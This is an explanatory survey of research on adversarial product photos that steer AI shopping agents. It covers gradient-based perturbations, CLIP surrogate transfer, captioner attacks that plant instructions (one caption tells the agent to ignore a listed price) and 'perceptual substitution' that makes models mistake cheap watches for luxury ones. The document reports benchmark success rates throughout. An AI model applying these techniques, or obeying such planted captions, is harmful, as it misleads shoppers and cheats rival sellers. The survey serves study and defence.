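# Adversarial Product Images That Steer AI Shopping Agents

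## How a shopping agent reads a page, and what a perturbed photo is

A shopping agent is an AI system that looks through product listings for a user and recommends, selects or buys one of the products. Many agents process the product photos as well as the text, and on large marketplaces the sellers supply those photos. An adversarial product image is a listing photo that the seller has altered so that agents will favour the listing. Some alterations are obvious, such as a nicer background or a slogan across the picture. Others change the colours of individual pixels by amounts that a human shopper would probably never notice.

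The agent reads the photo with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on VLMs. Because a VLM only produces text, other software has to turn that text into clicks.

### One purchase, click by click

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tests web agents on 910 tasks across a self-hosted shop, classifieds site and forum. One example is "Buy me a green hoodie under $10." An agent needs the pictures to handle this request, because a seller may not write "green" anywhere in the listing.

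*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's work into four stages, which the agent repeats for every click. The browser first renders the page of search results, and the agent's software takes a screenshot. The software also lists everything a user could click (product cards, buttons, the search box) and gives each element a label, often a number. In a common scheme called Set-of-Marks, a script draws a numbered box around each of these elements on the screenshot, so the third hoodie on the page might be number 21.

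Next the VLM receives the screenshot, the list and the user's request. It replies in prose, for instance that the next action is to click element 21 because it matches the product. Then a parser extracts "click" and "21" from the reply and discards the reasoning. Finally a browser-automation program, such as Playwright in the test suite *VisualAgentBench* (2024), finds the element labelled 21 and clicks it. The software takes a screenshot of the new page, and the loop repeats until the order for the hoodie has gone through.

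The labels can change between visits. If the shop reorders its results, the same hoodie may be number 14 next time, with different competing listings (the other products on the page) around it. So a seller who wants the agent's click needs a photo that works wherever the listing appears. The seller can change only that photo, not the page's code, the user's request or anyone else's photos. In the web pages that Wu, Shah and colleagues tested in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), the photo made up less than 5% of the pixels.

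### Screenshots, captions and product data

Some agents read the page as text instead of a screenshot. The text is usually the accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers produce for screen readers and similar tools. The outline contains no pictures, so a separate captioning model writes a short description of each photo, and the software inserts it as alt text. In place of the hoodie photo, the main model receives only a phrase like "a green sweatshirt on a hanger". To mislead this kind of agent, an attacker has to make the captioner write a wrong description, which the main model can't check without a screenshot. Captioners are often small public models (Koh and colleagues used one called BLIP-2), so the attacker may be able to inspect the captioner even when the main model is secret.

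Many designs combine the two. The strongest agents that Koh and colleagues tested received the screenshot, the captions and the labelled elements together. On their shopping tasks, GPT-4 succeeded 9.23% of the time with page text alone and 16.74% of the time with captions added. Both figures are now out of date, but developers included the photos because of gains like this.

A third kind of agent requests structured product data through an API, an interface that programs use to exchange data, instead of reading the web page. The data contain fields such as title, price and rating. A photo can affect this kind of agent only if the data include it and the software passes it to a VLM. Whether an altered photo can reach a deployed agent therefore depends on which input the agent uses.

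### From pixels to vectors

A digital photo is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A language model works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so a vision encoder converts the pixels into vectors. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open VLMs from Alibaba, describes a typical layout in which the vision encoder feeds a small "merger" network, which compresses the vectors and fits them to the size the language model expects.

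According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's open VLM Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches with one vector each. Averaging over neighbouring patches then reduces the total to 256 vectors. At that resolution, a product photo that fills 5% of a screenshot becomes roughly 13 vectors. The language model receives them in the same stream as the words. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL models place the patch vectors in the language model's input as if they were word vectors.

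The vector that an encoder produces is called an embedding, and images with similar content get nearby embeddings. The best-known encoders of this kind belong to CLIP, a public family of models from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. For each batch of N image-text pairs, training adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings in the N true pairs become more similar and those in the N² − N false pairings become less similar. Similarity is measured as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. N was 32,768, so each batch contained over a billion false pairings. After training, a photo of a green hoodie and the words "a green hoodie"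 have embeddings close together in one shared space.

CLIP matters for shopping agents because many VLMs process images with its encoder or a similar one. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM popular with researchers, as connecting a CLIP encoder directly to a language model. The encoder in Qwen 2.5 VL starts with CLIP-style training. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL use encoders from SigLIP, a related family.

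The language model then uses attention to combine the vectors. For each new word of its answer, it calculates a weight for every vector in its input, patches and words alike, and blends the vectors in proportion to those weights. The photo patches should get a lot of weight when the answer depends on colour, and the text should when it depends on price. A change to a photo can therefore affect the answer by altering what the patch vectors encode or by making the model give them too much weight.

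### The perturbation and its budget

A perturbation is a small computed change to an image's pixels, made to alter what a model does with the image. The perturbation budget is the most that any colour value may change, and researchers write it as a fraction of the maximum value, 255. Under a budget of 8/255, a colour value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may become anything from 0 to 11, because colour values can't go below zero.

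Budgets differ between studies, so it is unwise to compare success rates without checking the budgets. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses 8/255 but goes up to 32/255 for some photos with prominent text, because VLMs are good at reading the text that identifies the real product. Han and colleagues use 16/255.

The budget limits how much each colour value can change, but not how many can change, so the attacker can alter all 1.92 million values in an 800 by 800 pixel photo. Random noise of the same strength has little effect on the embedding because its effects mostly cancel out. In a computed perturbation, the tiny changes all push the embedding in the same direction, so their effects add up.

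A budget also only approximates invisibility, because the same noise would be harder to see in a busy holiday snapshot than on a plain background. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2020), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, found that noise starts to show in the plain white backgrounds of most product photos, so they capped their attack at 20 small steps.

### How the attacker finds the right pixels

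The photo has 1.92 million values to adjust, too many for trial and error, so attackers use gradients. The attacker chooses a score to raise, such as the similarity between the photo's embedding and that of a luxury product, or the probability that the VLM writes "click element 21". The score's gradient lists, for each colour value, how fast the score would change if that value increased slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. The attacker uses it to adjust the image while the model stays fixed. Developers train models with the same calculation, but they adjust the model instead of the images.

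The standard method is projected gradient descent. Each round does this to every colour value x:

new x = clip(x + step × sign(gradient))

The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, up or down. The clip (the "projection") moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. With a step of 1 and a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 whose gradient stays positive rises by 1 each round until it reaches 128, where the clip keeps it. If the gradient changes sign, the value starts to fall. The method is called "descent" because researchers usually write the problem as lowering an error, which is equivalent to raising a score. Zhang and colleagues ran 15,000 rounds per image.

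All of this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's parameters and can therefore calculate the gradient. Han and colleagues assume this access only while the attacker prepares the photo, when the attacker has the agent's code and its open-weight VLM. At the moment of purchase, their attacker controls only the photo. In the grey-box case, the attacker has a close relative of the agent's model, such as the base model the developer built it from. In the black-box case, the attacker sees only the agent's answers. An attacker can estimate gradients from answers alone, but Cohen and colleagues say that even efficient pixel-by-pixel methods take tens of thousands of queries or more.

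Black-box attackers usually compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, one they can inspect, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the model they can't inspect. Zhang and colleagues used several public CLIP encoders at once as surrogates, maximising the summed similarity between the altered photo and the target across all of them. They also applied random alterations to the photo during the computation, which makes the result less dependent on the quirks of any one encoder.

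It isn't obvious that perturbations should transfer between models. Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that encoders with different architectures share low-level visual representations, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead the others. This is plausible given how many encoders have had CLIP-like training, but the mechanism hasn't been demonstrated. It does fit one pattern in the literature. Perturbations that make a model misrecognise the content of a photo transfer fairly consistently, while those meant to make it obey hidden commands or drop its safety training transfer unreliably. For a seller facing a closed commercial agent, making a cheap watch register as an expensive one therefore seems more likely to work.

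### Recommender systems came first

Recommender systems were ranking products for each customer long before shopping agents existed. By 2020, some of them used product photos to do it, running each photo through a public image model and feeding the resulting vector into the ranking. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*, a 2020 overview of the field, describes an early demonstration in which a barely visible change to the pixels reordered such a system's rankings. TAaMR, an attack from the same year, perturbed a product's photo so that an image classifier would place the product in a more popular category.

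Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, attacked the ranking itself. Using menswear from Amazon and second-hand fashion from Tradesy, they promoted products that nobody had bought yet, because a recommender has little except the photo to judge those by. Their most powerful attacker was an insider who knew the system's internal representation of every user. The attack raised the number of users who had an average new product in their top five from 35 to more than 20,000, out of roughly 34,000. Liu and Larson rightly treat that figure as an upper bound, since few sellers have inside access and the perturbation budget was a generous 32/255, at which the noise can become visible.

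Liu and Larson's more realistic attacker knows only the public image model and one bestseller, and perturbs the photo until its vector lies close to the bestseller's. For the menswear, the bestseller was a pair of Levi's 501 jeans. Five years later, Zhang and colleagues used essentially the same method against commercial VLMs, with CLIP encoders as the image model. Liu and Larson also tried an attack that needed no computation, pasting a picture of the jeans next to the shoes for sale. On one of the three recommenders, this put the average new product into the top five of 582 users. Both of these weaker attacks did much less on Tradesy, partly because the coat used as the bestseller didn't rank very high itself.

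Cohen and colleagues studied an attack on a recommender whose inner workings the seller doesn't know. They split the gradient into two parts. The seller uses the public image model to calculate exactly how a photo's features respond to its pixels, then estimates how the product's score responds to those features by submitting slightly different photos and watching the score. They call this a black-box attack, but it is closer to what others would call grey-box, because the seller has access to part of the system.

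In February 2024, Mo, Liao and colleagues extended this worry to agents in *A Trembling House of Cards?*. They imagined a user asking an all-purpose agent for cheap and comfortable summer t-shirts. A malicious seller edits the product photos to make inferior shirts resemble higher-end ones, or hides a message about a 50% discount in the background where people won't see it. The scenario was one of twelve attacks in a position paper that used a hypothetical agent and included no shopping experiment. That June, Wu and colleagues tested attacks on agents using 200 adversarial tasks they wrote for the VisualWebArena sites. Their image attacks perturbed a single picture on the page, within a budget of 16/256, and hijacked every agent design they tried at least some of the time.

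## What counts as steering an agent's choice

A seller steers a shopping agent when an altered photo makes the agent pick a listing more or less often than it would with the original photo on the same pages. The comparison is necessary because the agent might have picked the listing anyway.

Zhang and colleagues add a second condition, that an outside observer must accept the altered photo as ordinary. For a shop, this observer is a human or automated auditor who might inspect the photo later. A photo with "choose this product" written across it would fail this condition. But visible edits can also change an agent's choices, so it is simpler to measure steering and concealment as separate properties. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, measured concealment by telling GPT-4.1 that someone had manipulated one of the eight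 items on a page and asking which one. It identified the item with the perturbed photo 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Because the test used a model, it doesn't establish what a human shopper would notice.

### What the seller controls

The standard attacker in this literature is a seller who can replace their own listing image but can't change the page's code, the listing's position, the competing listings or the user's request. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) uses a strict version of this attacker. The seller knows what type of grid the shop uses to display products, but not where the listing will appear or what will surround it. The photo must still show the real product, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

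These limits are hard to meet. If a category has 50 rival products and a page shows five listings, the seller's photo can appear in more than a million combinations of position and competitors, and one fixed perturbation has to work on most of them. Han and colleagues' attacker knows the typical requests on a site, but not the request a particular user will make.

Sellers can also rewrite their product descriptions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, an earlier version of the agent robustness paper discussed above, Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) leave the text unchanged because users are more likely to notice changes to it. Jiang and colleagues allow changes to both the photo and the description, so a success rate for their combined attack doesn't measure the photo's effect alone. Their attacker can also see what users ask for.

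Other studies give the attacker more information about the page. In *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025), the attacker can see the competing images but can't edit them. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) starts with an ordinary merchant but assumes that the merchant also has the screenshot the agent will see, or equivalent knowledge of the layout. Qian and Kang acknowledge that this attacker is stronger than a seller who just uploads a photo. Someone with the screenshot can fit the perturbation to one arrangement of the page and ignore the others.

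An attacker's control over the page is separate from their access to the model. Seip and Hein's seller knows very little about the page but has white-box access to the agent's model or its base model. Jiang and colleagues' seller can edit more of the listing but sees only the agent's answers. It is hard to say which attacker is more realistic without knowing which agent the shoppers use.

### What the seller is trying to achieve

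A targeted goal requires the agent to pick the listing, or perceive the content, that the attacker chose. An untargeted goal requires only that the agent depart from its normal behavior. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests both. In its web shop, the agent chooses among five product cards, and the attack succeeds only if the agent picks the particular wrong card whose photo the attacker perturbed. In a separate test with questions about text in photographs, any drop in accuracy counts as success. If a perturbation makes a normally correct shopping agent pick at random among the four wrong cards, the attack scores 100% on an untargeted measure but 25% on a targeted one, and the seller earns money only from the 25%.

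Promoting one's own listing is therefore a targeted goal, while sabotage is usually untargeted, because it succeeds if the agent buys anything except the rival's product. This should make sabotage easier, other things being equal. Promotion also hurts rivals, because every extra pick would otherwise have gone to another listing on the page, but it spreads the loss among them.

Attacks also differ in whether they make the agent violate the user's request. If someone asks for a t-shirt and all five listings are suitable, as in Seip and Hein's shop, the seller only needs to influence which one the agent picks. The user still gets a t-shirt, so most of the harm falls on the other sellers, although the user loses too if the agent passed over a better shirt. It is more serious when an attack makes the agent violate a stated requirement. Qian and Kang ask the agent for the cheaper of two products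 and count the attack as a success when the agent picks the more expensive one. With the original photos, the agents did this only 2–4% of the time.

Manipulation is also easier to detect when it makes the agent break a user's requirement. A user who asked for the cheapest kettle and received the most expensive one can point to the error on the receipt. When several kettles fit the request, no single purchase looks wrong, and the manipulation would show up only in how often the agent picks each kettle across many purchases.

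Some requests fall between the two. Wu and colleagues imagine a user who asks for the planter with the most plants. The request has a correct answer, but the agent has to count the plants in the photos to find it, so a seller who can alter what the agent perceives can change which planter seems to have the most.

The last distinction is whether the attack has to change a ranking, a click or a completed purchase. Older attacks on recommender systems changed a ranking, and a person then decided what to buy. Most experiments on agents measure a single choice or click. Han and colleagues measure the click and the completed purchase or booking separately. On tasks from 13 websites, an agent called SeeAct clicked the attacker's listing in 90.0% of cases and completed the transaction in 86.9%. They attribute 90.6% of the remaining failures to obstacles such as loading errors, pop-ups and login pages.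 The agent seldom changed course after the click, so the click is a reasonable proxy for the purchase with this kind of agent. It would be a worse proxy with an agent that opens several product pages before deciding or asks the user to approve the order.

### A rival's photo and a product the agent already liked

An ordinary seller can't edit a rival's photo, so sabotage by photo requires extra access. A marketplace might let several sellers contribute pictures to a shared product page, or the attacker might publish a comparison article and choose the pictures for both products. Zhang and colleagues tried sabotage with a photo of an Apple Watch. Sabotage is still steering, since the altered photo changes what the agent recommends, but its success rate doesn't measure what an ordinary seller could do from their own account.

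A high selection rate doesn't show that a perturbed image steered the agent if the agent already favoured the product. Suppose an agent picks a certain kettle on 90 of 100 pages, and picks it on 90 pages again after the seller perturbs the photo. The selection rate is 90%, but the perturbation hasn't changed it. This could easily happen in practice. In Seip and Hein's experiments, the agents consistently favoured some products and passed over others, even though the average clean rate was close to the 20% that random choice among five products would give.

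Han and colleagues deal with the problem by keeping only the cases where the agent originally picked something else, so every success is a real change of choice. But this leaves out cases where the agent would have chosen the listing with its original photo and doesn't choose it with the perturbed one. Kang and colleagues instead start with images that agents chose only 14% to 21% of the time. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but we learn less about sellers whose photos were already good.

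A perturbation that makes the agent pick a kettle more often is steering by the definition above, even if that kettle is the best one on the page and the user ends up with a better kettle. The definition describes an effect on the agent and leaves open whether the seller did anything wrong.

### VisualWebArena-Adv

VisualWebArena-Adv, the first benchmark in this line of work, consists of 200 tasks that Wu and colleagues wrote for the VisualWebArena sites. For each task, they took an existing user request and randomly chose one image that the best available agent had seen while carrying it out. They picked a template for the attacker's goal, such as "different color" or "add the item to cart", and wrote a specific goal from it. The attacker's goal needed different success criteria from the user's, so that the agent couldn't fulfil it just by doing as the user asked.

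The agent started on the page with the chosen image, so it was certain to encounter the attack. Afterwards a program checked the result, for example by looking for the target product in the cart or for particular words in the agent's reply. The best agent could complete only 17% of the original VisualWebArena tasks, so Wu and colleagues restricted the benchmark to tasks it could do. Without an attack, it succeeded on those tasks 82% of the time.

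The attacker's goals can be divided into two types. In "illusioning", the agent keeps pursuing the user's request but misperceives something, such as a product's colour, price or number of reviews. In "goal misdirection", the agent pursues a different goal, such as leaving a positive comment when it was supposed to look for a product. The attack templates include sabotage as well as promotion, since one of them is "do not select the item".

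The captioner attack exploits agents that rely on a separate captioning model, in this case the open model LLaVA. The attacker picks a caption z and looks for the perturbation δ of the photo x that makes the captioner most likely to write it:

maximise log P(z | x + δ), within a budget of 16/256

The attack can produce captions that contain claims and instructions that a normal caption wouldn't. One that it produced word for word described a jet ski in a driveway, then said it was the cheapest item on the page at $500 and told the reader to ignore the labelled price of $3,500. Others were plain orders in capital letters. A photo could therefore mislead an agent about a price that doesn't appear in the photo.

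The CLIP attack is for agents without such a captioner. The attacker writes a false description y⁺, such as "a red chair", and a description y⁻ of what the photo really shows, such as "sofa". The perturbation then maximises the following score, summed over four public CLIP models that serve as surrogates:

similarity(photo, y⁺) − similarity(photo, y⁻)

The second term and using several CLIP models both helped a good deal. On goals about visual features, 71% of the perturbed images made GPT-4V describe the false content. That rate fell to 46% without y⁻, and to between 9% and 31% with only one CLIP model.

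The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. "Own captions" means the agent's main model first described each picture itself. Wu and colleagues give no misdirection results for the CLIP attack.

| Agent's model | Captioner attack, illusioning | Captioner attack, misdirection | CLIP attack, no captions | CLIP attack, own captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 57% | 21% | 43% |
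| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 28% | 12% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 45% | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 11% | 18% | 34% |

The captioner attack hardly affected what the main model saw, although it looks much stronger. When Wu and colleagues showed the perturbed images directly to GPT-4V, it described them accurately in 95% of cases and never produced the attacker's caption. The agent relied on the false caption even though its screenshot showed the product correctly. When the main model wrote its own captions, the attack's success rate dropped to 5% or 6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's low misdirection rate may be due to OpenAI's training it to prioritize some sources of instructions over others.

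With the CLIP attack, the model does misperceive the photo, but the agent doesn't always act on the error. Across all types of goal, GPT-4V gave the false description for 58% of the perturbed images when it saw them on their own. In the full task, without captions, the GPT-4V agent achieved the attacker's goal only 21% of the time. Part of the reason is that a product photo is small and has text around it. Wu and colleagues tested this with a simple page of four images, asking the model to pick the one that matched the false description. The attack worked 55% of the time with a large image and no text, and 13% of the time with a small image next to text about its true content.

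A seller who can't predict the user's request needs an image that works for more than one. When an attack had worked once, Wu and colleagues tried the same image with a different request on the same page. The captioner attack worked again in 67–87% of cases and the CLIP attack in 56–70%.

All four models are now old, and only some of the tasks involve shopping. The rates also depend on the version of the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues, who cite the paper under its later title, put the CLIP attack's success rate at 10% on selected tasks.

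### Why the published success rates can't be compared

When Seip and Hein ran the CLIP attack in their own web shop, agents picked the attacked product 19.7% of the time. They picked it 20.7% of the time without the attack, so the attack had no effect. The similar figure for GPT-4V in the table, 21%, does reflect a real effect, because an agent in VisualWebArena-Adv would seldom fulfil the attacker's goal by accident.

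An attack's reported success depends on how it is measured. Suppose a seller tests a perturbed kettle photo on 100 pages of five listings each. The agent picks the kettle on 20 pages with the original photo and on 60 with the perturbed one. One researcher reports a success rate of 60%. Another subtracts the clean rate and reports a gain of 40 percentage points. A third counts only the 80 pages where the agent had originally picked something else. If the agent still picks the kettle on the original 20 pages, it switched to the kettle on 40 of the other 80, a rate of 50%. The same result could also be reported as a tripling of sales.

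A researcher can't calculate the 50% from the other two figures. If the perturbed photo lost all 20 of the original picks and won 60 new ones, the selection rate would still be 60%, but the share of flipped pages would be 60 out of 80, or 75%. The researcher has to record both choices for each page to find the true share.

The studies introduced so far make different choices about all this:

| Study | Listings | What counts as success | Clean rate |
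|---|---|---|---|
| Seip and Hein | 5, all suitable | the agent picks the seller's product | 20.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 8, several suitable | the agent picks the seller's item | 12.5% if choice is random |
| Qian and Kang | 2, one suitable | the agent picks the expensive product | 2–4% |
| Han and colleagues | varies | the browser clicks a listing it did not click before | 0%, by design |

Even with the same measure, a rate depends on how many listings share the page. Odds can help here. In the kettle example, the odds of a pick rose from 20:80, or 0.25, to 60:40, or 1.5, which is a sixfold increase. Suppose that the agent gives each listing i a score sᵢ and picks it with probability

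exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

If a perturbation adds b to one listing's score, that listing's odds increase by a factor of exp(b), no matter how many competitors there are. The same sixfold increase in odds on a page of eight equally attractive listings would therefore take the kettle from 12.5% to about 46%, rather than 60%. Real agents may not choose this way, but the calculation shows why a rate from an eight-listing page will tend to look worse than one from a five-listing page.

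Relative changes can mislead in the opposite direction. When Jiang and colleagues perturbed only the photo, GPT-4.1's selection rate rose from 11.8% to 18.8%, which they report as both a gain of 7.0 percentage points and a relative increase of 59%. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.7, far less than in the kettle example.

Kang and colleagues report a 100% success rate for three models, but their search for an altered image stops once the agent picks that image at least 1/n of the time on a page of n images, which is the rate expected by chance. The 100% may therefore mean that every image reached that rate, not that the agent picked it every time. In Seip and Hein's shop, the same method gave a selection rate of 17.6%, slightly below the clean rate. Seip and Hein say the altered images often looked unnatural.

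The measured rate also depends on how invalid runs are counted. Seip and Hein leave out runs in which the agent chose nothing or gave an unreadable answer. These are usually under 2% of their runs, but if 10 of the 100 kettle runs were invalid, leaving them out would raise the rate from 60% to 67%. Sample size affects how precise the rate is. Jiang and colleagues ran 100 rounds for each model and setting in their main experiment. With 100 independent trials, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

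In Han and colleagues' tests on VisualWebArena, an adapted captioner attack succeeded about 9% of the time, compared with up to 75% in Wu and colleagues' original experiments. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to the attack aiming at the model's intermediate text and not at the final click. This may be part of the reason, but Wu and colleagues had already scored what the agent did to the website, so stricter scoring can't account for the whole drop. The difference is hard to explain because the two experiments also used different captioners, main models and tasks.

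Finally, a high selection rate could come from a photo that agents click whatever the user wants. Han and colleagues measure this with a "mis-trigger rate", which is how often the agent selects the attacker's listing when it is on the page but irrelevant to the request. The rate was between 1.8% and 3.0% for their own attack, and between 5.1% and 12.3% for an older attack that inserts instructions into the page's text. This measure needs a clean rate as well. If users on another 100 pages ask for a toaster, and the agent buys the kettle on 3 of them with the original photo but on 30 with the perturbed one, the perturbation has raised the mis-trigger rate from 3% to 30%.

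## Photos that make the model see a different product

A seller can steer a shopping agent by altering a product photo so that the agent's model sees a better product than the one on sale. In this attack, called perceptual substitution, the seller might perturb the photo of a cheap watch until the model takes it for a Rolex, while a person still sees the cheap watch. Zhang and colleagues tried it on commercial models with watches, shoes and a screenshot of Amazon search results. They call the general idea "AI authority laundering", because the shopper hears the seller's false claim from an assistant that seems neutral.

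### Moving a photo towards another product

The seller starts with two pictures, the photo s of the product on sale and a target picture t of the product that the model should see. The seller then looks for an altered photo x whose embedding is close to the target's. With public encoders f₁ to fₖ, the problem is:

maximise sim(f₁(x), f₁(t)) + … + sim(fₖ(x), fₖ(t)), with every colour value of x within ε of its value in s

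Here sim is cosine similarity and ε is the perturbation budget, usually 8/255 in these experiments. The commercial model doesn't appear in the formula, so the attack depends on transfer from the public encoders.

Summing the similarities from several encoders guards against a perturbation that works on only one of them. Suppose the cheap watch starts with a similarity of 0.5 to the Rolex in each of three encoders, a total of 1.5. Raising only one similarity to 0.9 brings the total to 1.9, while raising all three to 0.7 brings it to 2.1, so the search selects the second perturbation. A perturbation that works on three encoders at once is more likely to work on a fourth that the seller has never seen.

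Zhang and colleagues trace the technique to 2016, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) had already used CLIP as a surrogate for attacking VLMs. That paper compared matching the words the attacker wants the model to produce with matching a picture generated from those words. Matching the words scored higher on the surrogate, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, credit the 2023 paper with showing that matching a picture works better overall. The 2024 CLIP attack on web agents used words as its target.

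Zhang and colleagues deliberately used the old method because they wanted a lower bound on what attackers can do. A seller with a better algorithm should do at least as well.

### Why the model's answer is honest

With perceptual substitution, the model does what the user asked and accurately reports what it perceives. The perturbed photo contains no instruction, unlike a web page with hidden commands that get the model to obey someone other than the user. It also doesn't get the model to abandon its rules, as a jailbreak does. If the two photos really did show a Rolex and a Casio, recommending the Rolex would be defensible. Training a model to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted commands therefore doesn't address the problem. The seller also benefits from the model's honesty, since a recommendation from an assistant known for lying would be of little use to the seller.

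To plan an attack, Zhang and colleagues imagine a "perception oracle", an attacker with complete control over what the model sees. The user sees one picture, while the model sees another and answers accurately about it. If that answer doesn't help the attacker even in this ideal case, no perturbation of this kind will.

If a user asks for the cheapest kettle on the page, making a $30 kettle look like a $200 one gains the seller nothing, because the honest answer depends on the prices in the text. If the page lists a watch at $50 and the model identifies it as a $10,000 Rolex, an honest model might well conclude that the watch is a fake and warn the user. The seller would probably do better to make it look like a respectable $150 watch, even though the most famous brand makes the best demonstration of the attack.

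The seller also doesn't write the shopper's request. In some of the paper's other attacks, the attacker chooses both the picture and the prompt, and can look for a pair that work together. A seller has to choose a target that wins under whatever requests shoppers make, which favours general qualities such as "new" or "well made" over a match with one particular request.

### Watches, shoes and an Amazon page

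In the clearest product test, Zhang and colleagues showed ChatGPT and the other models in their study photos of a $50 entry-level watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, and asked which to buy. Every model recommended the G-Shock. After the researchers perturbed the photo of the $50 watch towards a Rolex Submariner, every model recommended the $50 watch instead. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and Meta. Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbation without access to any of them, which makes the models' agreement the most impressive part of the result.

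The before-and-after comparison shows that this is steering, but it covers only one pair of photos, and the models saw only the photos. The prices, titles and reviews in a real listing would have given them other reasons to prefer the G-Shock.

The shoe test uses the same setup with a larger perturbation budget, 16/255. A user shows Grok, xAI's assistant, a new pair of shoes and a worn-out pair and asks which to buy. Grok recommended the worn-out pair when its photo was perturbed towards Nike Air Jordans. This result is notable because anyone can see that a shoe is worn out, whereas a cheap watch can pass for an expensive one in a small photo.

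The third test comes closest to a shopping agent at work. It used ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with ChatGPT built in. Zhang and colleagues took a screenshot of Amazon's top results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's photo with one of a candy watch, perturbed to make the model identify it as an Apple Watch. The user said they wanted a luxury watch, asked which of the first three to buy, and told the assistant to answer only left, middle or right. Atlas chose the candy watch in the middle, saying its style and build looked "more premium".

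This answer is striking, but the test has weaknesses. An assistant choosing at random would pick the middle watch a third of the time, and there is no result for the same page with the unperturbed candy photo. The experimenters replaced the photo, so the listing presumably kept the title and price of a real smartwatch, whereas a real listing for a candy watch would probably mention candy. Atlas also only made a recommendation, without opening the product page, putting anything in a basket or paying.

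Researchers can no longer repeat the test on Atlas, the original product. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, Atlas stopped working on August 9, 2026, and OpenAI has since brought its computer-use features to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome.

The last product test is the sabotage case mentioned earlier. All six models initially recommended a $400 Apple Watch Series 11 over a $280 Samsung Galaxy Watch 8. Zhang and colleagues then perturbed the Apple Watch photo towards a toy candy watch, using a very small budget of 4/255. They write in one place that most of the models switched to the Samsung, and in another that all of them did.

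These four cases use a handful of images that the researchers selected by hand. They show that the attack can work on a product photo, but not how often it would. The paper's abstract reports success rates of 22–100% over hundreds of attacks, but Zhang and colleagues measured those rates for other uses of the attack, mainly making models misidentify people and getting images past content filters.

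### Hiding a thing is easier than choosing what it becomes

The experiments on recognising people are still informative, because they measure separately how often the model stops recognising the original person and how often it names the target person. Zhang and colleagues took photos of ten celebrities and perturbed each one towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. They asked four models who was in each image. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 were left out because they refuse to identify people.

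The targeted rate is the share of images for which the model named the celebrity the attacker chose. The untargeted rate is the share for which it failed to name the real one. The last column is the targeted rate divided by the untargeted rate.

| Model | Targeted rate | Untargeted rate | Share of failures that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% | 56% |
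| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% | 26% |

The attack nearly always hid the real person, but on Gemini it produced the chosen person in only about a quarter of those cases. The geometry of embeddings suggests why. The photos that a model recognises as one celebrity occupy a small region of its embedding space. A big enough move in almost any direction takes a photo out of that region, but reaching another celebrity's region requires roughly the right distance and direction. The attacker aims using public encoders, and the commercial model's embedding space is laid out somewhat differently, so the photo ends up slightly off target. The targeted attack then fails, though it still counts as an untargeted success because the model no longer recognises the real person.

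Part of the gap arises because the experiment counts a model saying that it doesn't recognise the person as an untargeted success. The experiment also gives no failure rate for the original photos alongside the untargeted rates, so those rates include any celebrities the models would have failed to recognise anyway. These are very famous people, so such failures probably don't explain much of the gap.

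The gap should run in the same direction for products, since the argument from geometry doesn't depend on faces, but its size could be very different. The celebrity test requires the model to name the exact target, so a mere resemblance doesn't count. A seller doesn't need an exact match. If the model mistakes the $50 watch for some unspecified luxury watch, the seller gets the recommendation even if the model never sees a Rolex. But a photo that lands halfway between a watch and nothing in particular may do worse than the original, which would help a saboteur and hurt a seller trying to promote their own listing.

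The Apple Watch case fits this account. In the celebrity experiment, a budget of 4/255 gave targeted success rates near zero on every model, yet the same budget was enough to steer models away from the Apple Watch. The saboteur only needed the watch to stop looking like a $400 Apple product, not to look like candy. Another possible explanation is that a watch and a toy watch already look alike, so a smaller change to the photo was enough. Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations worked more often between celebrities of the same gender than between genders, although they compared only ten people. One pair of watches isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

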